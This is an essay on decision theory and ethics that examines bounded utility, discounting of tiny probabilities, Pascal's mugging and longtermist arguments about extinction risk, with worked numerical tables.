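Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies applies to ceilings on the value of lives. Suppose a planner values *n* lives at 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*), where *k* is a trillion. A small project would create 30 trillion lives, and a large one would create far more and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. In exactly the cases where the large project would succeed, however, 30 trillion people already exist in a galaxy the planner can't reach. The planner gives additional lives in those cases only about a ten-trillionth of their usual weight, and so prefers the small project.

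This example depends on the link between the project's success and the number of distant people. If the two were independent, the planner would still prefer the large project, because the planner's function has the same exponential form as the one in Russell's reply to Wilkinson. Other bounded functions, such as *y*/(*y* + 100), don't guarantee this.

The exponential form solves only part of the problem, because uncertainty about the background may be linked to what an action would achieve. In Barrett's example, you are almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are the only one. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big, and the other adds a single life if it is small. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second option has the higher expected value. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, because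 it means preferring a tiny chance of a tiny gain to a near certainty of a huge one.

### When everyone would prefer the other option

Even if each extra life is as good as the last, a planner can cap utility by adding up everyone's welfare and applying a bounded function to the total. The LessWrong discussion *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* contains this proposal, using the arctangent, and notes that this method can rank any prospects involving only finite populations.

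Kosonen shows that this combination can recommend a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. It violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some. For example, suppose a thousand people can either each have 50 more years for certain or face a single coin toss that decides whether they all live 110 more years or all die now.

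| | 50 years each | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years for each person | 50 | 55 |
| Each person's expected utility, using 1 − e^(−*T*/1000) | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Planner's expected utility, using 1 − e^(−total/10,000) | 0.993 | 0.500 |

Every person prefers the coin toss, even if her own utility has an upper limit. But a total of 50,000 years brings the planner's utility so close to its upper limit that the planner won't risk those years for a chance at 110,000.

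The conflict is related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the planner and the people affected all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects Ex Ante Pareto, then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. If everyone has equal weight and the number of people has no limit, the sum has no limit either.

Many people would side with the planner because the coin toss could kill everybody at once. But a planner that cares only about total welfare can't give that reason, since it sees nothing bad in everyone dying together beyond the years lost. Kosonen doesn't use the result to choose between remedies for fanaticism, because ignoring tiny probabilities violates the same principle. The result also doesn't count against an upper limit on the value of one's own life, where only one person's interests are at stake.

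### In defence of timidity

The word "timidity" makes the bounded agent sound worse than it is. An agent with 10,000 certain years already has 99.995% of the value it could get from any longer life. A trillion years would add at most the remaining 0.005%, so accepting a 0.1% risk of losing everything to get them would lower its expected value. The agent is risk-neutral about value. Anyone who finds its refusal absurd is assuming that the extra years are enormously valuable, which the agent denies.

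This defence works only if there are facts about how much better one life is than another that don't depend on which gambles an agent would accept. If there are, the critic needs an argument that the value of a life has no limit. The feeling that a trillion years must be far better than 10,000 is a weak argument for that.

The number 1,000 in the formula is also much lower than it needs to be. Replacing it with a larger number *k* postpones the odd refusals:

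| *k* | Smallest chance of an endless life that beats 500 certain years | Lifespan beyond which the agent refuses a 0.1% risk for any gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 39% | 6,900 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 2,000 | 6.9 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 2 million | 6.9 billion years |
| 10 trillion years | 1 in 20 billion | 69 trillion years |

An agent with *k* at ten trillion still turns down option B, and it refuses a 0.1% risk for an endless life only if it is already sure of 69 trillion years. Most of the drawbacks then arise only in lives far longer than anyone expects to live. However, boredom and repetition no longer justify a ceiling this high. The main reason to accept it is that it gives the desired answer about option B.

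Another reason for a limit is that, as Kosonen explains, standard versions of expected utility theory imply that utility is bounded. If it isn't, some St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility, and so does any positive chance of playing it. Even the smallest chance of playing, with immediate death otherwise, must then be better than 500 years of life for certain. This violates the continuity axiom, as an infinite prize does.

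The upper limit therefore follows from widely accepted axioms and isn't just an ad hoc fix, at least if the axioms apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If they apply only to gambles with finitely many, an unbounded value function can satisfy them all.

Agents who place no upper limit on value can also lose money needlessly. Kosonen describes someone who owns a ticket like the Petrograd gamble, which always pays slightly more than the St Petersburg gamble. She knows that whatever prize she wins, she will then want to pay $100 to exchange it for a St Petersburg ticket whose prize hasn't been drawn yet. To prevent this, she pays $50 now to receive no further offers, though she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer.

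An agent that values years by the function above avoids this problem. It values the St Petersburg gamble from the last section about as much as ten certain years, so it would keep any result of 16 years or more. It also avoids infinity obsession.

These points make it reasonable to put an upper limit on the value of a person's own survival. But they don't show that a happy person's later years are worth almost nothing, and they do little to explain why people who live later should count for less.

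### Long shots that a ceiling allows

A ceiling stops tiny chances from outweighing every certain good, but a tiny chance can still outweigh a certain good that is small enough. With *k* at 1,000, a patient who has one day to live should give up that day for a 1 in 300,000 chance of living forever. Few people would object, since the patient gives up so little.

In Pascal's Mugging, Bostrom's 2009 thought experiment, a stranger promises to use magic to help quadrillions of orphans in another dimension if Pascal hands over ten livres. Kosonen points out that a planner with a ceiling on value will still pay something, because even a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling has some value. It won't give away everything it owns, though it might if the stranger keeps coming back. If our agent thought there was a one in a billion chance that a stranger could make it immortal, it should be willing to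 give up about half a minute of its life.

A ceiling can even make long shots attractive that otherwise wouldn't be. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived well, but there is a faint possibility that someone falsified the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, and another would benefit a few people if the records are false. If a good past brings the world close to the ceiling, the second policy can be better, because there is much room for improvement only if the past was terrible.

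Doubt about the ceiling itself is harder to contain. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the function above, but gives 1% credence to the view that every year counts equally. She treats this moral doubt like any other uncertainty and averages the two views, scaled so that they agree about the value of the first moments of life. The average is

0.99 × 1000 × (1 − e^(−*T*/1000)) + 0.01 × *T*

and the second term has no ceiling. By this measure, 500 certain years are worth about 395, and a 1 in 100 billion chance beats them once the lifespan exceeds about four quadrillion years. If she had been sure that every year counts equally, 50 trillion would have been enough. Her confidence in the ceiling raises the price of the long shot about eightyfold.

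Beckstead and Thomas derive this from Harsanyi's theorem, with moral theories in place of people. If someone maximises expected utility, never goes against a ranking shared by all the theories she takes seriously, and gives any credence to a theory that puts no upper limit on value, then her own utility has no upper limit either. Some philosophers think she should act on the theory she finds most probable instead of averaging across theories. She could then refuse option B without being certain that the value of her life has a limit.

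## Giving tiny probabilities less weight

An agent can also refuse option B without capping the value of its life, by giving very small probabilities less weight than expected value theory does. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible, however large the prize. Philosophers call this "discounting" small probabilities, which is different from discounting later years. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational agents may do this but don't have to, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they must.

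A case described by Kosonen shows that maximising expected utility can go badly even for an agent that makes many choices. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss. Heads creates an astronomical number of happy planets, and tails puts everyone on Earth through fifty years of agony. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. If the prize is big enough, an agent with unbounded utility accepts every offer, and everyone almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

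### Choosing a threshold

Three defenders of the idea have named the probability below which they would ignore an outcome:

| | Threshold | Where it comes from | Option B's chance (1 in 100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | the difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37 | ignored |
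| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | a fair coin landing tails about 50 times in a row | counted |

Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, but option B's chance of success is about 20,000 times his own, so his threshold doesn't exclude it. Smith's version may not exclude option B either, because he allows that the threshold might not apply to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and option B has only two.

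The simplest rule removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the other probabilities to add up to one, and then calculates expected utility as usual. With Buffon's threshold, option B becomes certain death within ten seconds, so the agent takes the 500 years.

But this rule depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a person has 40 years left on average, with a constant hazard rate of 2.5% a year. Her chance of dying on any particular day is at most about 1 in 14,600, which is below Buffon's threshold. If each date of death is a separate outcome, the rule removes all of them and leaves nothing to evaluate. If we group the dates by decade, they all count.

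Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. That doesn't help here, because an agent that values every extra day prefers each lifespan to one a day shorter. The agent could lower its probability threshold until some lifespans count again, but if we measure lifespans exactly instead of in days, each has a probability of zero.

The rule also treats a chance of a million years as worthless if its probability is below the threshold, even when the only alternative is certain death. An agent could avoid this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that it would still make mistakes. Here is her example with years in place of dollars, and a threshold of 3% to keep the numbers simple:

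| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 100 years | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 years | 100 years | 100 years | 0 |

Treatment 2 is never worse and sometimes 90 years better. But the chance of 100 years is below 3% with either treatment, so the agent ignores it. Treatment 1 is then worth 5.05 years (10 years with probability 0.50/0.99) and Treatment 2 exactly 5 (10 years with probability 0.49/0.98), so the agent chooses Treatment 1, even though it is the worse treatment.

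Ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes solves this problem but can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose the agent ignores any state with a probability below 2%, and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A gives 1,000 years if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing. Ticket B always gives 10 years. Ticket C gives 1,000 years if the number is 1, and otherwise one year. The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of 1,000 years counts and is worth 20 years. It prefers B to C, because a 1% chance doesn't count. But it also prefers C to A. Both tickets give 1,000 years on a 1, but only A does on a 2, so the agent treats 1 and 2 as separate states and ignores both. On every other number, C gives one year and A gives nothing.

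### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas work out a better version, called tail discounting, though they don't accept it. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the worst and best outcomes, up to a total probability of ε at each end. It then ranks prospects by the expected value of what remains, using the rest only to break ties. These cuts stay the same size, unlike Wilkinson's, which shrink towards nothing.

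This rule can handle a continuous range of lifespans, because it only matters how much probability lies beyond a point, not how much lies exactly on it. With ε at 1 in 100,000 and years valued equally, it gives these results:

| Prospect | Expected lifespan | Value after cutting the tails |
|---|---|---|
| 500 certain years | 500 years | 500 years |
| Option B | infinite | almost nothing |
| The St Petersburg gamble | infinite | about 17 years |
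| A 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years | 11,000 years | about 1,000 years |

The last row shows the main weakness of tail discounting. A chance of 1 in 100,000 counts only as a tie-breaker, no matter how long the life. But at 1.1 in 100,000, the agent will give up 500 certain years for any life longer than about 500 million years. Without tail discounting, 45 million would have been enough. As Beckstead and Thomas say, taking a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than taking one just below it.

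Near the threshold, the agent also becomes extremely timid. It never prefers a chance just below the threshold to one just above it, even if the first offers 10⁸⁰ years of life and the second only one year.

The rule does little to protect an agent who trades with the devil. The agent accepts each trade as long as its chance of surviving the night stays above ε, so it makes 11,507 trades and stops with only about a 1 in 100,000 chance. To stop while its chance is still 50%, it would need to cut off half the probability at each end, which would leave nothing in the middle.

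A tiny chance can also keep its full weight if the agent already has a fair chance of the same outcome. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of living a trillion years. Most of that chance lies outside the top tail, so an additional chance of 1 in 100 billion counts in full and is worth ten years. Kosonen makes a similar point about people who think they may well go to heaven.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most practical choices make a tiny difference to probabilities that aren't themselves tiny. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a middling chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Tail discounting treats such differences just as expected value theory does.

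### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's theory gives extra weight to bad results without using a threshold. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the next-worst outcome, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the total is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious. Given equal chances of living 10 years and 100 years, the cautious agent is sure of 10 years and has a 50% chance of another 90, so it values the prospect at 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 32.5 years, compared with the expected 55.

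For a chance *p* of living *y* years and otherwise nothing, the calculation has only one term:

*r*(*p*) × u(*y*)

For any fixed *p*, *r*(*p*) is positive, so if *u* has no upper limit, a long enough life makes the product of *r*(*p*) and *u* as large as we like. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² that values every year equally will accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades, because each trade multiplies the value of its ticket by 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98.

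A much more cautious agent would still accept tiny chances, but only of a longer life. Suppose *r*(*p*) = e^(1 − 1/*p*), which falls so quickly that a 10% chance gets a weight of about 1 in 8,000. A chance of 1 in 100 billion then gets a weight of roughly 1 in 10^(43 billion). This agent still prefers that chance to 500 certain years if the number of years on offer has a little over 43 billion digits. The salesman in the Lifespan Dilemma offers much longer lives than that.

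The agent could set *r*(*p*) to exactly zero for small *p*, but that would bring back a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, in which *r* stays infinitely close to zero up to ε, rises in a straight line until 1 − ε, and then stays infinitely close to one.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose someone ignores any risk below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and each day she is offered a small treat that carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. She accepts every time. After 40 years, her chance of having survived all the treats is about 48%.

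Smith and Monton reply, as Kosonen reports, that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The whole series of treats has a 52% chance of killing her, which is far above any threshold. The advice is sensible, but it requires a way to decide which choices belong together. If she groups only the treats she takes in one month, the risk is about 1 in 670, which is too high to ignore, but she may be able to ignore it again if she counts each flavour as a different kind of choice.

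In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to reject long-shot efforts to help the distant future without also rejecting ordinary precautions such as seat belts. If a seat belt saves one life in ten million trips, then under Buffon's threshold nobody has a reason to wear one on any single trip.

The risks can also add up across people. Suppose ten million people can each have a lollipop at a one in a million risk of death. Each person ignores the risk and wants the lollipop. If they all take one, ten of them will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000, which Buffon would treat as zero. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must reject Ex Ante Pareto, because a policy can look better to every person and still be almost certain to kill somebody for trivial benefits.

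Tarsney shows that the problem remains if the agent ignores all small differences in probability, not just those in the tails. Imagine four equally likely cases and an agent that ignores any loss that occurs in only one of them. (A threshold of 25% is absurdly high, but it keeps the table short.) Each trade adds a year of life in every case, then takes away five years in one case:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Expected years |
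|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.25 |
| After four trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent likes every trade, because it gains a year in three cases out of four. After four trades, it has exchanged five certain years for four. The same thing happens at any threshold, though a lower one requires more trades. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a thousand trades turn 1,001 certain years into 1,000.

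Tarsney's proof uses only three modest assumptions: any outcome could be at least slightly better, a better outcome for sure is preferable to a worse one for sure, and preferences never go round in a circle. He concedes that an agent with a threshold of one in a quadrillion would be hard to exploit, since the circle would take at least a quadrillion steps, but he still considers the circle a serious problem.

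### Paying to lose a choice

Tail discounting avoids the simple rules' mistakes about which treatment is better, but Kosonen shows that a seller can exploit an agent that uses it. This version of her example replaces money with survival. A patient has 40 years left and cuts off 1% at each end of every prospect. She has a 98% chance of getting one extra day of life. Otherwise, she faces a coin toss that adds the day on heads and kills her at once on tails, but she may decline the toss and keep her 40 years.

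She can plan to decline the toss or to accept it:

| Plan | Death now | 40 years | 40 years and a day | Extra time after cutting the tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the toss | 0 | 2% | 98% | 0.99 days |
| Accept the toss | 1% | 0 | 99% | 1 day |

The 1% chance of death falls entirely within the tail she ignores, so she prefers a plan to accept the toss. But if she reaches the toss, she will decline it, because her chance of death will then be 50%. She foresees this at the start, so she will pay a seller a small fee to take away her right to decline. She has then paid for a prospect she could have had for free, and given up an option that any sensible person would want to keep.

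She could avoid the fee by deciding in advance to accept the toss and sticking to that decision. Kosonen replies that nobody should accept a 50% chance of disaster for a trivial gain just because an earlier plan called for it. We can also change the numbers so that the toss is almost certain to kill her. If her chance of reaching the toss is just above 1%, she will still want to commit to it beforehand.

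This is probably the most serious objection to tail discounting, because the plan is bad even if no seller appears. The patient accepts a 1% risk of losing 40 years to gain a 1% better chance of a single day.

### Requiring only that agents avoid dominated options

Tarsney concludes from the circular trades that someone who dislikes fanaticism can say it is rational to turn down long shots, but shouldn't say it is irrational to take them. In many cases, an agent may have no preference between a modest certain gain and a tiny chance of an enormous one. It can choose either, as long as it treats its choices as binding. After three trades in the table above, it must refuse the fourth, because that would leave it with four certain years when it could have kept five.

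Tarsney has separately proposed a rule of this permissive kind, which forbids only stochastically dominated options and permits everything else.

For a single lifespan, this rule permits either option. Option A gives a much better chance of living at least a year, but option B gives a better chance of living more than 500 years, so neither dominates the other.

The result can change if the agent cares about a larger total that it is already very unsure about, as in Wilkinson's example about ancient history. A certain gain of *g* lifts the total over a given level only if the background falls short of that level by *g* or less. A chance *p* of a huge prize lifts it over the level in a fraction *p* of all the cases where the background falls short. To dominate, the gamble must do at least as well at every level. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution whose scale, *s*, is much larger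 than *g*, and the prize is large enough, this requires roughly

*p* > 0.72 × *g*/*s*

In the ancient history example, *g* was one life and *s* was 1,000 lives, so the one in a thousand chance passes this test. A one in a million chance fails it, however large the payoff, and the agent may choose either way. For option B's chance of 1 in 100 billion to dominate one certain life, the scale would have to be at least 72 billion lives.

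Background uncertainty therefore makes some long shots compulsory and leaves others optional, depending on how small the certain gain is compared with the uncertainty. An agent that cares about everyone's years of life might have to choose between adding 500 years for certain and taking a 1 in 100 billion chance of adding a vast number. It would have to take the chance only if its background uncertainty had a scale of at least about 36 trillion years. That is more than 100 times the total years that eight billion people have left if they each live another 40.

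If the background uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a gamble that could fail never dominates a certain gain, however likely it is to succeed. Far down the lower end of the curve, nearly all the outcomes below a given level are only just below it, so the certain gain raises more of them to that level than the gamble does. Tarsney's rule therefore requires people to take long shots only if they consider extreme background values fairly likely. It offers little guidance to someone who cares only about her own survival and is choosing between A and B.

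### Pascal's mugging

Under Bernoulli's proposal, we ignore a tiny probability even if there is excellent evidence for it. A different objection is that we lack good grounds for the tiny probabilities in these arguments. On this view, a tiny probability would count in full if it were well founded.

Yudkowsky introduced the standard example in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused, a number far larger than a tower of seven trillion threes. In Bostrom's version, as Kosonen retells it, the stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra happy days for paying. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the stranger is honest, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

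This last step assumes that Pascal's belief falls more slowly than the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this assumption in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Very few people, perhaps one in *N*, can have power over the fate of *N* people, so the chance that you are one of them should fall at least as fast as *N* rises. This is a good reason to doubt claims about vast numbers of people, but it applies less easily to years of Pascal's own life, because a longer life doesn't add people who might have been in his place.

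Pascal may have other reasons to distrust larger promises. It costs a liar no more to promise a trillion years than a thousand, and a trillion years is much harder to provide. The question is how fast his belief should fall. Suppose he gives a one in a billion chance to a promise of 1,000 years, which makes it worth about 32 seconds of life. For longer promises of *N* years, the value depends on the rate at which belief falls:

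| Years promised | Belief falls as 1/√*N* | Belief falls as 1/*N* | Belief falls as 1/*N*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 seconds | 32 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 billion | 9 hours | 32 seconds | 32 millionths of a second |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 year | 32 seconds | almost nothing |
| 10²¹ | 1,000 years | 32 seconds | almost nothing |

With the square root, Pascal gives the largest promise in the table only a one in a billion billion chance, but that promise is still worth 1,000 years to him. If an agent values every year equally, its belief in a promise must fall at least in proportion to the number of years promised, or larger promises will be worth more to it.

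Many people think that simpler claims deserve more belief, so the probability of a claim should depend on how long it takes to state. Probabilities assigned this way can fall far more slowly than the promised number of years grows, because some enormous numbers are very short to write. The expression 10^(10^10) takes about ten characters. Even if each character made a promise of that many years 100 times less credible, they would lower its probability only to 1 in 10²⁰, while the number of years has ten billion zeros.

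If the probability falls in exact proportion as the promised lifespan grows, Pascal is protected from any single promise, but his expected lifespan can still be infinite. When his chance of living more than *N* years falls as 1/*N*, every tenfold range of lifespans adds the same amount to his expectation, so the total is infinite, as it was for the hazard 1/(100 + *t*).

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

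Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another reply in 2011. He argued that we should combine a rough estimate of expected value with a prior, which is what we would have expected before seeing the estimate, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. On his view, we shouldn't take the estimate literally even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

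If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow bell curves, the calculation is simple. Let the prior have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and let the estimate be *X* with a standard error of *e*. The adjusted value is

*X* × σ²/(σ² + *e*²)

Suppose, for instance, that new medical treatments add zero years of life on average, with a standard deviation of five years. A patient reads estimates of what four treatments would add to her life:

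| Estimated gain | Standard error | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 50 years | 50 years | 6 months |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 9 days |

The 50-year estimate with a small error loses half its value, while the one with a large error loses 99%. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, larger claims eventually become worth less than smaller ones. Beyond that point, a mugger who promises more without offering better evidence makes Pascal less willing to pay.

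This works well for ordinary exaggerations, but the protection against enormous claims comes mostly from the prior's bell-curve shape. With a standard deviation of five years, a gain of 1,000 years is 200 standard deviations from the average, and its probability under the prior is less than 1 in 10⁸⁶⁰⁰. Nobody's experience of medicine could justify that much confidence. Such a prior would rule out a treatment that stops ageing even if the first thousand patients were still healthy 200 years later.

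If the patient doubts her prior even slightly, her adjusted estimates can become very large again. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the bell curve is the wrong model and that she should take the estimates at face value. An estimate of a trillion years is then worth at least 1,000 years to her after every adjustment. To prevent this, her doubt must shrink at least as fast as the claims grow, so she still has to decide how quickly belief should fall.

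Neither reply affects option B as the LessWrong commenter posed it, because the thought experiment fixes the chance at 1 in 100 billion. But if a stranger made the offer, the patient could reasonably ask why the chance wasn't a million times smaller, and refuse until she got an answer.

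## The same reasoning applied to humanity's survival

The evidence that humanity could have a very long future comes from astronomy rather than a stranger's promise. Astronomers can estimate how long the Earth will stay habitable and how long stars will shine, although nobody knows how likely people are to survive that long. The possible gain is also many lives rather than one longer life, which makes it harder to argue that its value has an upper limit.

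### Astronomical waste

With advanced technology, enormous numbers of people could live happily across the reachable part of the universe. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that every year of delay in getting there is a loss, because people who could have had good lives never exist. His more cautious estimate is ten billion people around each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our local supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each person lives for a century, one second of delay prevents about 30 trillion lives.

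This looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth ten million years of delay. (Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence favours much shorter delays because it counts only people already alive.)

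Bostrom calls the resulting rule "maxipok", according to LessWrong's entry *astronomical waste*. The name stands for the maximum probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

Like the earlier advice to choose the treatment with the best chance of a very long life, maxipok depends on what counts as success. If settling one galaxy is enough for an OK outcome, maxipok rules out swapping a 90% chance of settling one galaxy for a 1% chance of settling a thousand. Expected value theory would favor the swap, because it raises the expected number of galaxies from 0.9 to 10.

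### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. Tarsney and Wilkinson identify three premises in the simplest argument for longtermism: value adds up across lives, every life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, and an option is worth its expected value. These closely match the first three premises of the argument for the long shot, with lives in place of years, and they face the same problem if expected values are undefined.

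The remaining premise is that people can do something now that will still matter in the far future. Most effects fade, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that extinction is permanent and that humanity may also survive for a very long time. If an action changes whether humanity goes extinct or survives, its effects don't fade.

The number of future people at stake depends on where people live. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, roughly 10¹⁴ people have yet to be born. Settling the solar system could bring the number to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds can be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

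They compare spending to reduce extinction risk with spending on bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming ten billion people live in each century.

| Spending | Cut in risk per $100 | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ | Length of future needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
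| NASA's asteroid survey, to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 500,000 years |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | over 800 million years |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | over a million years |
| Making advanced AI safe | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 250 years |

Small probabilities enter this argument in two places. First, each $100 changes humanity's chance of survival by at most one in a trillion. Second, the largest futures dominate the average size of the future even if they are very unlikely, since even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. The estimate of 10¹⁸ requires only a one in a billion chance of settling the solar system.

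Someone who distrusts such chances can use 10¹⁴, the estimate for people on Earth alone. The NASA survey still beats bednets, but that money has already been spent. Of the other three, only AI safety clearly beats bednets, and its numbers are the least solid. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume that the chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

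A plain-language *Summary* of their paper gives two replies to the charge of fanaticism. The first is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. The second is that the probabilities may not be small enough for the charge to apply. This reply depends heavily on how dangerous later centuries will be.

### When every century is equally dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument without questioning expected value theory or the equal value of later lives. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, or five centuries if the risk is 20%.

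Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of getting through the century by *f* × *r*, and getting through is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by 1% gains a hundredth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.02%, because when the risk is higher, the same percentage cut removes more of it but the expected future that follows is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's value. Thorstad notes that lowering the risk by a trillionth might therefore do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

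He tries several ways of making the model more favourable to risk reduction. Here are the gains from a 10% cut, measured in present centuries:

| Assumption | Gain if the risk is 20% a century | Gain if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is equally valuable | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The *N*th century is *N* times as valuable as this one | 0.5 | 50 |
| The *N*th century is *N*² times as valuable | 4.5 | about 50,000 |
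| Equal value, and the cut applies to every century | 0.56 | 56 |

In every row but the first, the gain is much larger when the risk is low. In these models, then, a great danger makes reducing extinction risk matter less, although people often cite the danger as the reason it matters so much. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that pessimism about risk threatens the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

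### The time of perils

The pessimist's best response is that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation goes through a "time of perils" when it has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that technology. If it survives this period, the risk may become very low.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last another 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, raises the chance of getting through by 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 20% every century, the same cut would add only 0.01 of a century, 2,000 times less.

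The result depends on how soon the danger ends and how far it falls. Using Thorstad's formula, a 1% cut in this century's risk gains the following number of centuries if the risk is 20% until the perils end:

| Perilous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

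If the perils last 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving them all, so getting through this century adds little to its chance of reaching the safe period. The argument therefore requires not only that this century be unusually dangerous, but also that the danger end fairly soon and the later risk be very low.

For the largest estimates of humanity's future, the risk per century must be lower than any in the table. A billion years is ten million centuries, so humanity would need an average risk of about one in ten million per century to have even a 37% chance of lasting that long.

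Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. According to a summary of another of his papers, he also argues that leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude because they leave out morally relevant factors. It is also uncertain how many people a safe civilisation would contain, since a population need not grow to the largest number its resources can support.

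### How likely is lasting safety?

The essay *the discount rate is not zero* also predicts a lasting risk. It argues that existing threats will persist, new technologies will add more, and dangerous technologies will become cheaper and easier to get. It estimates a long-run 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, which gives an expected future of 8,200 more years and about a trillion more people.

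One commenter replied that a surviving civilisation will probably become very safe within a few centuries. Wealth and technology could protect it from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and settlements in space would prevent any local disaster from killing everyone. AI systems that all countries had inspected could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The commenter thought the risk might then be around one in a million per century.

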